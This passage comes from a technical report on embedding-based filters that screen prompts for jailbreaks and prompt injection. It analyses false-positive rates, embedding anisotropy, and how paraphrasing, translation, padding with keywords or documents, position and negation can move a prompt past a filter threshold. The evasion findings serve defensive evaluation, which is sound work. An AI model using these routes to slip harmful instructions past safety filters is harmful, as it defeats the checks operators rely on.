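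Whether 2% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged prompts. If the filter refuses them outright, 999 legitimate requests fail for every 19 attacks it stops. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate detector, the operator runs about 1,000 extra checks per 100,000 prompts, which may be reasonable, but the 81 attacks that the filter missed never reach the second detector.

At 19% detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one harmless prompt in 5,000, for half of the blocks to be justified. Akinrele and Gowda's largest test set contains 1,993 harmless prompts, too few to measure a rate that low. To measure it, an operator would have to run the filter on tens of thousands of harmless prompts from the service's own traffic.

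## How do wording, language and length change the decision?

The tests so far compared one collection of prompts with another. A filter can also change its verdict on a single request when someone rewords it, translates it or places it in a longer text. Such a change affects the decision only by moving the prompt's vector, so what matters is how far the vector moves, in which direction, and how close it was to the boundary. For a logistic regression with weights w and unit-length embeddings, a move from e to e′ changes the score z by at most

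|z′ − z| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖e′ − e‖ = ‖w‖ · √(2 − 2cos(e, e′))

In the earlier worked example, the filter blocked a prompt with z = 0.33, and its weight vector (0, 4, −4) has length 5.66. A rewording with a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original could get past the filter if it moved the prompt's vector straight towards the boundary. Most rewordings move the vector in some other direction, but a small change can still flip the decision for any prompt that scores near the threshold.

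Contrastive training should keep paraphrases close together, though it doesn't make their vectors identical. The direct evidence on paraphrases comes from guard models. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that slightly rewording an LLM's answer without changing its meaning can move a guard model's safety score across the threshold. Training the guard models to score paraphrases consistently made these changes much rarer without lowering average accuracy. An operator can run the same check on an embedding filter, without labelling anything, by counting how often its verdict differs between paraphrases.

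### One vector for everything in the prompt

A prompt's single vector represents a malicious passage together with all the text around it. Suppose a prompt has ten passages of equal length, one of which has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a stored malicious example, while the other nine are irrelevant. Assume that the prompt's embedding is the average of the ten passages' unit-length vectors, and that unrelated texts have perpendicular vectors.

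The dot product of the average with the stored example is then 0.9/10 = 0.09. The average has length √10/10 = 0.316, so the cosine similarity is 0.09/0.316 = 0.28, down from 0.90 without the nine irrelevant passages.

Most embedding models give unrelated texts a nonzero cosine similarity, so the last column repeats the calculation using 0.5 for any two unrelated texts.

| Text compared with the stored example | Unrelated texts at 0 | Unrelated texts at 0.5 |
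|---|---|---|
| Malicious passage alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Malicious passage with nine irrelevant ones | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| One irrelevant passage alone | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 0.00 | 0.67 |

In the last column the similarity falls less, but malicious text is harder to tell from harmless text. The gap between their similarities to the stored attack shrinks from 0.40 for single passages to about 0.05 for ten. The harmless ten-passage text is also closer to the stored attack than a single harmless passage is, because averaging cancels what is particular to each passage and keeps what they all share. A threshold of 0.6 classifies the single passages correctly but blocks both ten-passage texts, while a threshold of 0.8 lets both through.

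Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, give the general formula. If a text has k passages, and D is the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between pairs of them, then

average distance from the pooled vector to its passages = 1 − √(1 − D · (k − 1)/k)

With ten passages, this value is 0.68 for D = 1, 0.26 for D = 0.5 and zero for D = 0. In theory, mixing subjects therefore does a lot of harm, while repeating one passage does none, however long the text gets.

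A real model's layers mix the tokens of the joined text before pooling, so the model doesn't average finished passage vectors. Gao and colleagues tested whether the formula still applies, using the embedding model BGE-large and groups of ten sentences. They found a rank correlation of 0.88 between the variety of the sentences and their distance from the joint embedding.

They then tested retrieval, the task of finding the stored text that best matches a query. Repeating every stored sentence up to ten times almost never changed the best match. Joining each sentence to its neighbours or to random sentences kept the original best match only about 70% of the time, and less often for longer combinations. These results somewhat overstate the damage, because a query sentence can occur in several combinations, but the test counts only one of them as correct.

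*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) finds that contrastively trained embedding models tend to lose less information when averaging token vectors than the language models they started from. For one Nomic model, however, the paper's measure of this loss fell only from 0.139 to 0.122.

### Added keywords and translation: a Japanese export-control system

*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) is a small study of a real application that tests two simple filters against added words and a change of language. The filters are meant to protect a Japanese dialogue system that answers questions about export controls. They refuse anything off-topic, mainly to stop outsiders from using the system's LLM for free.

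The training data were 86 on-topic questions written by an expert and 86 off-topic ones from a Japanese safety test. The class-average rule in this study uses only the average of the on-topic questions and refuses a query whose cosine similarity to it is too low. The study compares this rule with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns from both groups and separates them with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side.

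For the keyword test, Rzepka and colleagues added one to five random terms from a 6,582-term trade-control vocabulary to the start of each off-topic query. For the language test, they translated 34 off-topic queries into English and added no terms. The table gives the share of off-topic queries refused. The keyword columns use the larger of two test sets, which has 336 queries.

| Embedding model | SVM, 1 → 5 terms | Class average, 1 → 5 terms | SVM, English | Class average, English |
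|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98% → 51% | 99% → 100% | 100% | 100% |
| bge-m3 | 97% → 70% | 71% → 29% | 97% | 82% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 98% → 68% | 55% → 9% | 97% | 100% |
| Japanese BERT | 96% → 64% | 71% → 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Japanese–English Sentence-BERT | 89% → 57% | 78% → 20% | 97% | 79% |

In tests by Rzepka and colleagues, the SVM refused more of the 336 queries than the class average did with four of the five embedding models, however many keywords were added. They conclude that the class average resists added keywords better, but their figures support this only for the fifth model, which is built on Gemma 2. The pattern was the same on the smaller test set of 34 queries, except that the class average overtook the SVM with Japanese BERT once four or more keywords were added.

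The near-perfect result with the Gemma 2 model also calls for caution, because Rzepka and colleagues measured only refusals of off-topic queries. A rule that refused nearly everything would have scored just as well. They suggest that the on-topic questions cluster so tightly that any added text, even on-topic vocabulary, pushes a query away from the cluster. If so, the rule might also refuse a genuine question that mentions several technical terms.

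Under translation, the SVM did better with two embedding models, tied with two, and did worse by one query with the fifth. The same caution applies, because nobody tested on-topic questions in English. Japanese BERT refused all 34 English queries, but a model made for Japanese may well place any English text far from Japanese questions. This filter errs by refusing unfamiliar text, whereas a filter that blocks prompts for resembling known attacks errs by letting it through, so high refusal rates here are no evidence that an attack filter trained in one language works in another.

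Retrieval results suggest that the effect of language will depend on the embedding model. In *PosIR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models across ten languages, with scores from 0 to 100 that were higher when the right document ranked nearer the top. The average score was 54 for non-English queries searching English documents, and 56 when query and document shared a language. But bge-m3 lost seven points, while another model gained nearly four. A filter for multilingual traffic therefore needs its own test in each language, with both harmless and malicious prompts.

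### Longer texts

Embeddings of long texts tend to lie close together, an effect called length-induced embedding collapse. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) isolated the effect by cutting 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With the embedding model BGE-base, the average cosine similarity between different comments rose from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. A similarity threshold chosen on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long prompts with one model but about right with another.

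One explanation for why the embeddings of longer texts crowd together is that the attention mechanism smooths out differences between tokens more strongly as a text grows. Gao and colleagues argue that the main cause is the variety of content that long texts usually have. In their experiment on scientific abstracts, joining random sentences crowded the embeddings together about three times as much as repeating one sentence to reach the same number of sentences.

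Retrieval also gets harder as documents get longer. The average score of the ten models in PosIR was 69 when the right document had up to 512 tokens and 41 when it had between about 1,500 and 2,000. NV-Embed-v2's score fell from 70 to 16, although the model accepts inputs of that length.

Longer inputs can make a fixed threshold unreliable even when a filter still ranks harmful documents above harmless ones. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) evaluates DeFuse, a prompt-injection detector that avoids dilution by scoring short overlapping windows of a document and keeping the highest score. On email text, its AUC was 1.000 for 20-word documents and 0.998 for 2,000-word documents. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, it flagged every harmless 2,000-word document. This must be partly because a longer document has more windows, and so more chances of a high score. If each window had an independent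 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 400 windows would have a 98% chance of at least one. A higher threshold for long documents helps, but to catch every injection at 2,000 words, DeFuse would still have had to flag 30% of harmless documents, compared with 0.2% at 20 words.

*LongPIBench* (2026) splits long inputs into segments of various sizes and similarly finds that no existing detector has a good balance between false alarms and misses at any size.

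The content of the added text seems to matter more than the amount. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries and gave them to five language models acting as input guards. The verdict changed in 11% of cases on average, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage caused most of the effect, and using up to ten added little for most of the models. Unrelated passages did less damage than relevant ones for three of the five guards. Dilution by averaging would predict the reverse, but the result doesn't contradict that prediction because these guards don't compress the prompt into one pooled vector.

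*Confidently Wrong* separates the effect of content from that of length more directly, in a test of two trained injection detectors. It surrounds the same instruction with 600 characters of either a coherent harmless document or neutral padding. ProtectAI's detector gave an average attack probability of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed the instruction in both cases, with probabilities near zero. Tests that use meaningless padding would therefore overestimate how well a detector like ProtectAI's works on real documents.

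### Position in the text

The dilution calculation weighted every passage equally, but embedding models usually give more weight to the beginning. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted placeholder text into documents and measured how similar the new embedding was to the old one. For one group of models, inserting text a fifth as long as the document reduced the similarity to 0.82 when the text went at the beginning and to 0.97 when it went at the end. The bias towards the beginning persisted when they shuffled the sentences, so it doesn't come only from writers putting important things first. They suspect the bias comes from training, because developers often cut off the ends of long training texts.

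Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined Wikipedia articles in every possible order and compared the joint embedding with each article's own embedding. With three German articles and the model jina-v3, the average similarity was 0.86 for the first article, 0.40 for the second and 0.36 for the third. In English, the figures were 0.79, 0.51 and 0.46. Mean pooling in jina-v3 doesn't prevent this bias towards the first article, because the layers before it have already changed the token vectors. The later an article came, the less its token vectors resembled those it would have had on its own.

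The effect of position also depends on language. With a second model, mGTE, the second article's similarity with the joint embedding was 0.69 when an English article followed a German one, but only 0.57 when a German article followed an English one. A German passage may therefore have less influence on a filter that uses such a model than the same passage in English, even in the same position.

Position bias grows with document length. For each model in PosIR, Zeng and colleagues compared the retrieval scores at the best and worst positions of the relevant passage. In documents of up to 512 tokens, the worst score was 18% below the best on average, and in the longest documents it was 41% below. Most models favoured passages near the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured those near the end. The same model had seemed almost free of position bias in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), which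 used English passages of 500 to 1,024 words, so a model that shows little bias on short English texts may still show it on longer or multilingual ones.

All these position measurements concern retrieval or the embeddings themselves. A classifier trained on attacks from many positions might compensate for some of the bias, but not for text that the embedding model never received. Lee and colleagues cut off the end of any input that exceeded a model's limit, and in a filter that does the same, the missing text can't affect the decision. A simple test is to place the same known attack at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical documents and compare the scores.

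### Negation

Negating a sentence can reverse its meaning but barely change its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from the embedding model SONAR, in which two long sentences that differ by two unimportant words have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and after one of them is negated the similarity is 0.98. This is a single pair, but *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found the same pattern in a small sample, where every model tested gave negated pairs a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as close in meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem to the way the field defines similarity, which mostly reflects topic.

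The embedding may still record the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text half of a model that handles both images and text, and finds that adding "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. If both embeddings have unit length, a shift of 0.31 leaves a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95, so the shift would hardly affect a similarity rule. A logistic regression could put a large weight on that direction, but it will learn to do so only if the training data contain prompts that differ mainly in a negation.

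Poor handling of negation would probably cause false positives in a filter, because a question about how to prevent something harmful has nearly the same topic as a request to do it. The harmless prompts with suspicious words in NotInject pose a similar problem. None of these negation studies tested a filter, so an operator would have to measure the effect with matched pairs of harmful and preventive requests.

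## How unevenly do embedding models spread texts?

Embedding models often give unrelated texts similar vectors. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, BGE-base gave different comments an average cosine similarity of 0.45 or more, while mpnet gave about 0.14. A model like BGE-base crowds its embeddings into some directions and leaves others nearly empty, an uneven spread called anisotropy. This matters to a filter because a similarity score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a shared topic with one model but ordinary for two unrelated texts with another.

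### The even case

Suppose a model spread texts perfectly evenly, so that each embedding was a random unit vector in d dimensions. To find how similar two such vectors u and v would be, turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along u. The cosine similarity is then simply v's first coordinate. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. This gives

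standard deviation of cos(u, v) = 1/√d

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. For d = 768, the standard deviation of their similarity is 0.036, so about 95% of random pairs have a similarity between −0.07 and 0.07. The standard deviation is 0.051 for d = 384 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. An average similarity of 0.45 in 768 dimensions is more than 12 standard deviations from zero. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) simulated evenly spread directions for growing d and found that similarities typical of transformer models would be very unlikely among them.

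In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) made the best-known early measurements by sampling 1,000 random word occurrences and comparing their vectors in each layer of three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. The average similarity was above zero in every layer after the input. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a "narrow cone", a phrase that later papers took up. The same method can be used on a filter's embedding model, but the figures don't carry over because they describe vectors of single words inside language models rather than embeddings of whole texts.

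### The mean vector

The average similarity of random pairs depends on only one property of the embeddings. Let μ be the mean vector, the average of the unit-length embeddings of a large and varied set of texts. Draw two texts independently from that set, with embeddings e and e′. Their cosine similarity is the dot product e · e′. For independent draws, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

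average of cos(e, e′) = (average of e) · (average of e′) = μ · μ = ‖μ‖²

The mean embedding μ is zero when the embeddings point equally in all directions, because they cancel out, and it gets longer the more they point the same way. Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured ‖μ‖ = 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, and 0.85 for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a larger one. The average similarity between two random sentences is ‖μ‖², which is about 0.04 for the first model and 0.72 for the second.

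The length of μ also determines how much room is left for differences between texts. Write each embedding as e = μ + r, where r is the part particular to that text. Since e has length one, the average squared length of r is 1 − ‖μ‖², which is 0.96 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. If r is nearly perpendicular to μ, as Ren and colleagues assume, then

cos(e, e′) ≈ ‖μ‖² + r · r′

With the second model, most pairs of texts, from unrelated to identical, score between about 0.7 and 1. A rule like "block anything above 0.7" would treat a typical pair of unrelated sentences as a match.

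A large mean vector is less of a problem for a trained linear classifier. Logistic regression computes w · e + b, which equals w · r + (w · μ + b). The term w · μ adds the same amount to every text's score, and fitting the offset b absorbs it. The problem therefore mainly affects rules that compare a raw similarity with a fixed threshold.

If the embeddings are pictured as a cone whose axis is the mean direction μ̂, most of them lie near the cone's surface rather than close to its axis, as Ren and colleagues note. They differ from each other in the many directions perpendicular to the axis. The average cosine similarity between an embedding and μ̂ is exactly ‖μ‖, which corresponds to an angle of about 32° for ‖μ‖ = 0.85 and 79° for ‖μ‖ = 0.19.

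### How to measure the mean vector

Ren and colleagues embedded 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, each between 64 and 512 characters long, and averaged the embeddings. This calculation requires no labels or attacks.

A mean vector depends on the texts as well as the model. If all the texts are recipes, whatever recipes have in common becomes part of μ. The published numbers vary accordingly. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, used sentences from seven datasets and found an average similarity of 0.018 for all-MiniLM-L6, half of what the Wikipedia sentences imply. For all-mpnet-base the figure was 0.016, far below what Liu and Shu found for an mpnet model on Reddit comments. An operator should therefore repeat the measurement on harmless prompts from the service itself, keeping their usual lengths because longer texts can have a longer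 mean vector.

The next step is to check that the embeddings have length one. Ren and colleagues checked 29 models and found that 28 produced vectors of length one and the other produced vectors of length about 4.3. For a model like that, the formula holds only after dividing each vector by its length.

Then comes the sample size. Even with a perfectly even model, the average of N random unit vectors isn't exactly zero. Its length is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 texts, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.003 for 100,000. In general the error of the estimated mean vector has a length of about

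√((1 − ‖μ‖²)/N)

A thousand varied texts are enough to tell whether ‖μ‖ is nearer 0.2 or 0.8. With that many texts, the mean direction can be estimated to within about 1° when ‖μ‖ is 0.85. When ‖μ‖ is 0.19, the typical error is 9°, and reducing it to 1° takes about 100,000 texts. An easy way to check the estimate is to compute μ separately on two halves of the sample and compare the results.

Ren and colleagues also checked whether μ depends on language for multilingual-e5-large-instruct. They averaged the embeddings of 10,000 sentences from each of ten Wikipedia editions, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. The mean vector had length 0.843, compared with 0.849 for English alone, and the two vectors were 13° apart. These figures imply that a random English sentence has an average similarity of about 0.69 with a random sentence in one of the other nine languages, only slightly below the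 0.72 for two English sentences. Most of what this model's embeddings have in common evidently does not depend on the text's language.

Prompts made more difference. This model accepts an instruction before the text that states the task. With an instruction for web search, μ had length 0.861 and turned by 8°, and with an instruction to classify the text, it had length 0.926 and turned by 30°. Ren and colleagues call the mean vector nearly unchanged across languages and prompts, but a 30° turn is a larger change than that suggests. The classification instruction also raises the average similarity of random pairs from 0.72 to 0.86, halving the remaining room for differences. A filter builder who adds such an instruction should therefore measure μ with it in place. These checks cover only one model, and another might react differently.

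### Variance is a separate matter

The mean vector records how far the embeddings lean one way, but not how they spread around their average. To measure that, subtract μ from every embedding and find the direction in which the remainders vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it in which they vary most, and so on. These are the principal directions. Call the variances along them λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The simplest measure is the share of variance in the top k directions:

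top-k share = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

It requires a choice of k. The participation ratio doesn't:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If k of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k, so it counts roughly how many directions the embeddings use. Dividing it by d gives the fraction of the available dimensions. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, propose a score with a longer recipe that simplifies to

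IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1)

IsoScore is 0 when all the embeddings vary along a single line and 1 when the variance is the same in every direction.

Another measure is the share of the total variance that belongs to the dimension with the most variance, where a dimension is one of the d numbers in the model's output vector. It is quick to compute because it needs no principal directions. Unlike the other measures, it changes when the coordinate axes are rotated. It equals 1/d when the variance is spread evenly, so it isn't quite comparable between models with vectors of different sizes.

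Three sets of unit vectors in three dimensions show how a large mean differs from concentrated variance. The even set is (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). The leaning set is (0.8, ±0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, ±0.6). The stretched set is (0.96, ±0.28, 0) and (−0.96, 0, ±0.28).

| Set | ‖μ‖ | Average cosine, ‖μ‖² | Largest share of variance | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
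| Even | 0 | 0 | 33% | 3 | 1 |
| Leaning | 0.8 | 0.64 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Stretched | 0 | 0 | 92% | 1.17 | 0.09 |

By average cosine, the stretched set looks as even as the first one, although its vectors nearly all lie along a single line, because their strongly positive and strongly negative similarities cancel out. The leaning set has a high average cosine, but it varies equally around its mean in two of the three dimensions and loses variation only in the third. With 768 dimensions, the same kind of lean would still remove variation in only one, and IsoScore would stay above 0.99.

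Rudman and colleagues conclude that average cosine doesn't measure isotropy. In one test, they moved a perfectly round ten-dimensional cloud of points away from the origin. Average cosine went from the value for a perfectly even spread towards the value for the most uneven one, while IsoScore stayed at 1. They define isotropy by variance alone, so a set of points centred away from the origin can still count as isotropic. A filter that compares raw similarities is also affected by how far the mean is from the origin, so it makes sense to report both ‖μ‖ and a measure of variance.

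They also attribute the higher average cosines in earlier studies to sampling noise, since some used only about 1,000 pairs. That seems unlikely, because the average of 1,000 independent pairs would be uncertain by only about 0.01 even if single cosines had a standard deviation of 0.3. Their advice to use far more points than dimensions is right for measures of variance, such as the participation ratio. With 10,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a perfectly even model would have a measured participation ratio of about 2,900 instead of the true 4,096. The error is much smaller for a model that uses only a few hundred directions.

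The mean direction of text embeddings is usually quite different from the direction in which they vary most. People sometimes compute principal directions without subtracting μ, and the top direction is then usually just the mean direction. Ren and colleagues compared the top directions with and without the subtraction for five models. Without it, the top direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with μ̂ for every model. With it, the similarity ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 and was below 0.1 for three of the five.

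### Values for 38 embedding models

Ren and colleagues published ‖μ‖ for 38 models, ranging from 0.19 to 0.86. This table gives a selection.

| Model | ‖μ‖ | Average similarity of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m-long | 0.79 | 0.62 |
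| bge-base-en | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| e5-small | 0.86 | 0.74 |

NVIDIA's jailbreak detector uses the Snowflake model. The model's long mean vector need not affect the detector much, because the detector's random forest learned its thresholds from the same model's embeddings. The risk is greater for a filter that blocks prompts when their similarity to known attacks exceeds a fixed threshold. Upgrading from bge-base-en to version 1.5 lowers the average similarity score of unrelated texts from 0.67 to 0.35, so a filter that kept its old threshold would probably miss many attacks it used to catch.

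Of the 38 models, 34 have a mean vector of length 0.5 or more, and 20 are at 0.75 or above. These proportions can't be assumed to hold for all embedding models, because Ren and colleagues favored models with long mean vectors. They were studying whether removing the mean direction improves benchmark scores, and when early results suggested that it helps most where ‖μ‖ is large, they preferentially added models with ‖μ‖ of at least 0.5. They disclose this, and say that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was the only model they deliberately included for its short mean vector. The audit does show that long mean vectors are common among well-known models and that the lengths vary widely.

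### Values for 19 encoders

Parupudi measured the lean and the variance on 19 models. Ten were contrastively trained embedding models, and nine were plain language models without such training. For the plain models, the embedding was the average of the token vectors or the last token's vector. In the table, the fraction of dimensions used is the participation ratio divided by d.

| Model | Contrastive training | Average similarity of random pairs | Share of largest dimension | Fraction of dimensions used |
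|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 0.954 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B | no | 0.466 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| BERT-base | no | 0.549 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | no | 0.445 | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | yes | 0.415 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | 0.4% | 37.1% |
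| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% | 11.9% |

GPT-2 is extreme on every measure. One of its 768 dimensions holds 41% of the variance, and its embeddings use only about two directions. E5-large is a real example of the leaning set. Random pairs of its embeddings are more similar than those of Qwen2.5-7B, but its largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance, about twice what an even split would give. E5-large is therefore more uneven than Qwen2.5-7B by average similarity but less uneven by variance.

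Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of sentence pairs to find out when cosine similarity is a poor way to compare embeddings, checking how well each measure's ranking agreed with human labels. In the nine models whose largest dimension held more than 1% of the variance, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the labels, and the best alternative raised this by 0.055. In the other ten models, cosine similarity reached 0.602, and the best alternative raised this by 0.001. The measures that beat cosine similarity either compare the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, so a single huge coordinate has less influence.

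The gain from switching measures correlated at 0.95 with the share of the largest dimension (0.91 without GPT-2), but only at 0.69 with average similarity. This fits the formula for the mean vector, because a large mean adds roughly the same ‖μ‖² to every score, which shifts scores relative to a threshold but hardly changes their ranking. Concentrated variance does change the ranking.

Parupudi then removed the top ten principal directions from each model's embeddings. In the nine concentrated models, this raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. In the ten well-spread models, removing the top directions lowered cosine's correlation slightly, by 0.014, so those directions held useful information. The datasets contain short, mostly English sentences, and none of the tests involved a filter.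 A trained classifier also gives each coordinate its own weight and is less affected by one large coordinate than cosine similarity is.

### Two models that break the pattern

Plain language models generally fall in the concentrated group and contrastively trained ones in the well-spread group. The exceptions are E5-Mistral, which is concentrated despite contrastive training, and multilingual BERT, which is well spread without it. In both cases, whether the alternatives to cosine helped depended on how concentrated the variance was, not on the training. Parupudi concludes that an operator should measure a model's spread rather than infer it from its training.

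That is good advice, but multilingual BERT is a weak exception. It differs from BERT mainly in the share of its largest dimension, 0.5% against 1.5%, and the 1% cut-off happens to fall in between. By the participation ratio, multilingual BERT is a typical plain language model. The two models use almost the same fraction of their dimensions, 6.9% and 6.5%, and both are far more concentrated than MiniLM, which uses 37%.

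E5-Mistral was trained from Mistral-7B, whose largest dimension holds 3.2% of the variance. Contrastive training lowered this only slightly, to 2.6%. SFR-Embedding-Mistral has the same base model and also had contrastive training, but its figure is 0.5%. The training objective alone evidently doesn't determine how much variance the largest dimension holds, and the training data or the amount of training may matter as much.

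How evenly E5-Mistral spreads texts also depends on the instruction placed before them. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks and computed the embeddings' IsoScores. Converting these scores back to participation ratios gives the approximate number of directions the embeddings use.

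| Model | Dimensions | Directions used, classification prompts | Directions used, search-query prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 20 | 280 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 24 | 313 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | 33 | 458 |
| mE5-large-instruct | 1,024 | 21 | 180 |
| Nomic | 768 | 120 | 163 |

E5-Mistral used 13 times as many directions with search-query prompts as with classification prompts. Its IsoScore in Parupudi's study was 0.008, close to the 0.006 for classification prompts and far from the 0.076 for search queries. With a different instruction, the model might have looked well spread and cosine might have done better, but this is a guess because the two studies used different texts.

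An uneven spread doesn't have to hurt accuracy on ordinary test data. Tsukagoshi and Sasano shortened the embeddings and trained logistic regressions on them for five classification tasks, one of which involved toxic comments. With only the first two of its 3,584 numbers, gte-Qwen2 averaged 76.3, slightly more than E5-large with all 1,024 (75.7). A classification prompt seems to make the model put the few distinctions these tasks need into a few directions and drop much of the other information. In a filter, this might discard whatever distinguishes a new kind of attack from harmless text, but none of these studies tested that.

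### Proposed cause: rare words

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trace the narrow cone to words that seldom occur. A language model predicts the next word by computing its internal state h and taking the dot product of h with a vector for every word in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After each prediction, training adjusts the word vectors:

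- the correct word's vector moves by a small multiple of (1 − p)h, towards the state
- every other word's vector moves by the same multiple of −p h, away from the state

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word. Training often pushes a common word's vector toward h, but it pushes the vectors of thousands of rare words almost only away from h. If the states h tend to point in one direction, the rare words' vectors all drift in roughly the opposite direction and end up close together.

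The 2019 paper proves this for a word that never occurs, with all other parameters fixed. If some direction has a negative dot product with every state, moving the word's vector in that direction keeps lowering the loss, so the vector grows without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the states, the smallest convex region containing them all. The paper argues that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers, makes this almost certain in practice. It also proves that, if the loss is well behaved, the best vector for a sufficiently rare word lies close to the best vector for a word that never occurs.

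The empirical evidence comes from a transformer trained to translate English into German. Its word vectors lay in a narrow cone, and nearly all pairs had a positive cosine similarity. Word2Vec, an older method that learns word vectors differently, spread its vectors around the origin. Rare words make up more than 90% of the translation model's vocabulary, so the mechanism can affect most of its word vectors.

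The theory explains word vectors in models that generate text and use the same vectors to read and predict words. A text embedding model built on such a language model starts with these vectors, but it turns them into the final embedding through many layers of processing, and it has had a further round of training. Rare words could contribute to a long mean vector without being its main cause.

### Proposed cause: self-attention

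Godey and colleagues tested whether rare words alone explain the unevenness. They measured average similarities in models that read characters or bytes instead of words, which have few rare units or none. All of these models had high average similarities in at least one layer, and those that work purely with characters or bytes seemed to have the highest. Transformers for speech were also uneven, with an average similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Most transformers for images were uneven too, but most image models based on convolutions, an older design without self-attention, were close to even.

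In self-attention, each token gets a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. To concentrate on a few tokens, the model needs some of these products to be much larger than others. Godey and colleagues propose that this is easier when vectors point partly in a common direction.

They first tested it on an untrained BERT block with random inputs. The outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were, and adding the same long vector to every input made attention more selective. They then used saved checkpoints to track queries and keys through BERT's training. In almost every part of the attention mechanism, the average query and the average key came to point in similar or opposite directions, which makes their dot products large in magnitude. Attention also became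 more selective during training.

This suggests that attention causes the lean, but doesn't show it. Training may favour selective attention, which then pulls the vectors to one side, or something else may drive both. Godey and colleagues say that they show a correlation and that selective attention might be possible without a lean. The word "inherent" in their title also goes further than their results, since two of their image transformers, MiT and ViT, showed little or no lean. Ethayarajh also found the narrow cone in ELMo, a recurrent network without self-attention.

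For several models, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT, they found no significant correlation across layers between the length of the mean vector and the average cosine similarity. This is probably because they averaged the raw internal vectors, whose lengths vary from layer to layer, so a longer mean vector can simply reflect longer vectors. For unit vectors, the average cosine similarity is exactly ‖μ‖². Their result is therefore not evidence that high average similarities come from something other than vectors leaning in a shared direction.

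### Proposed cause: the training objective

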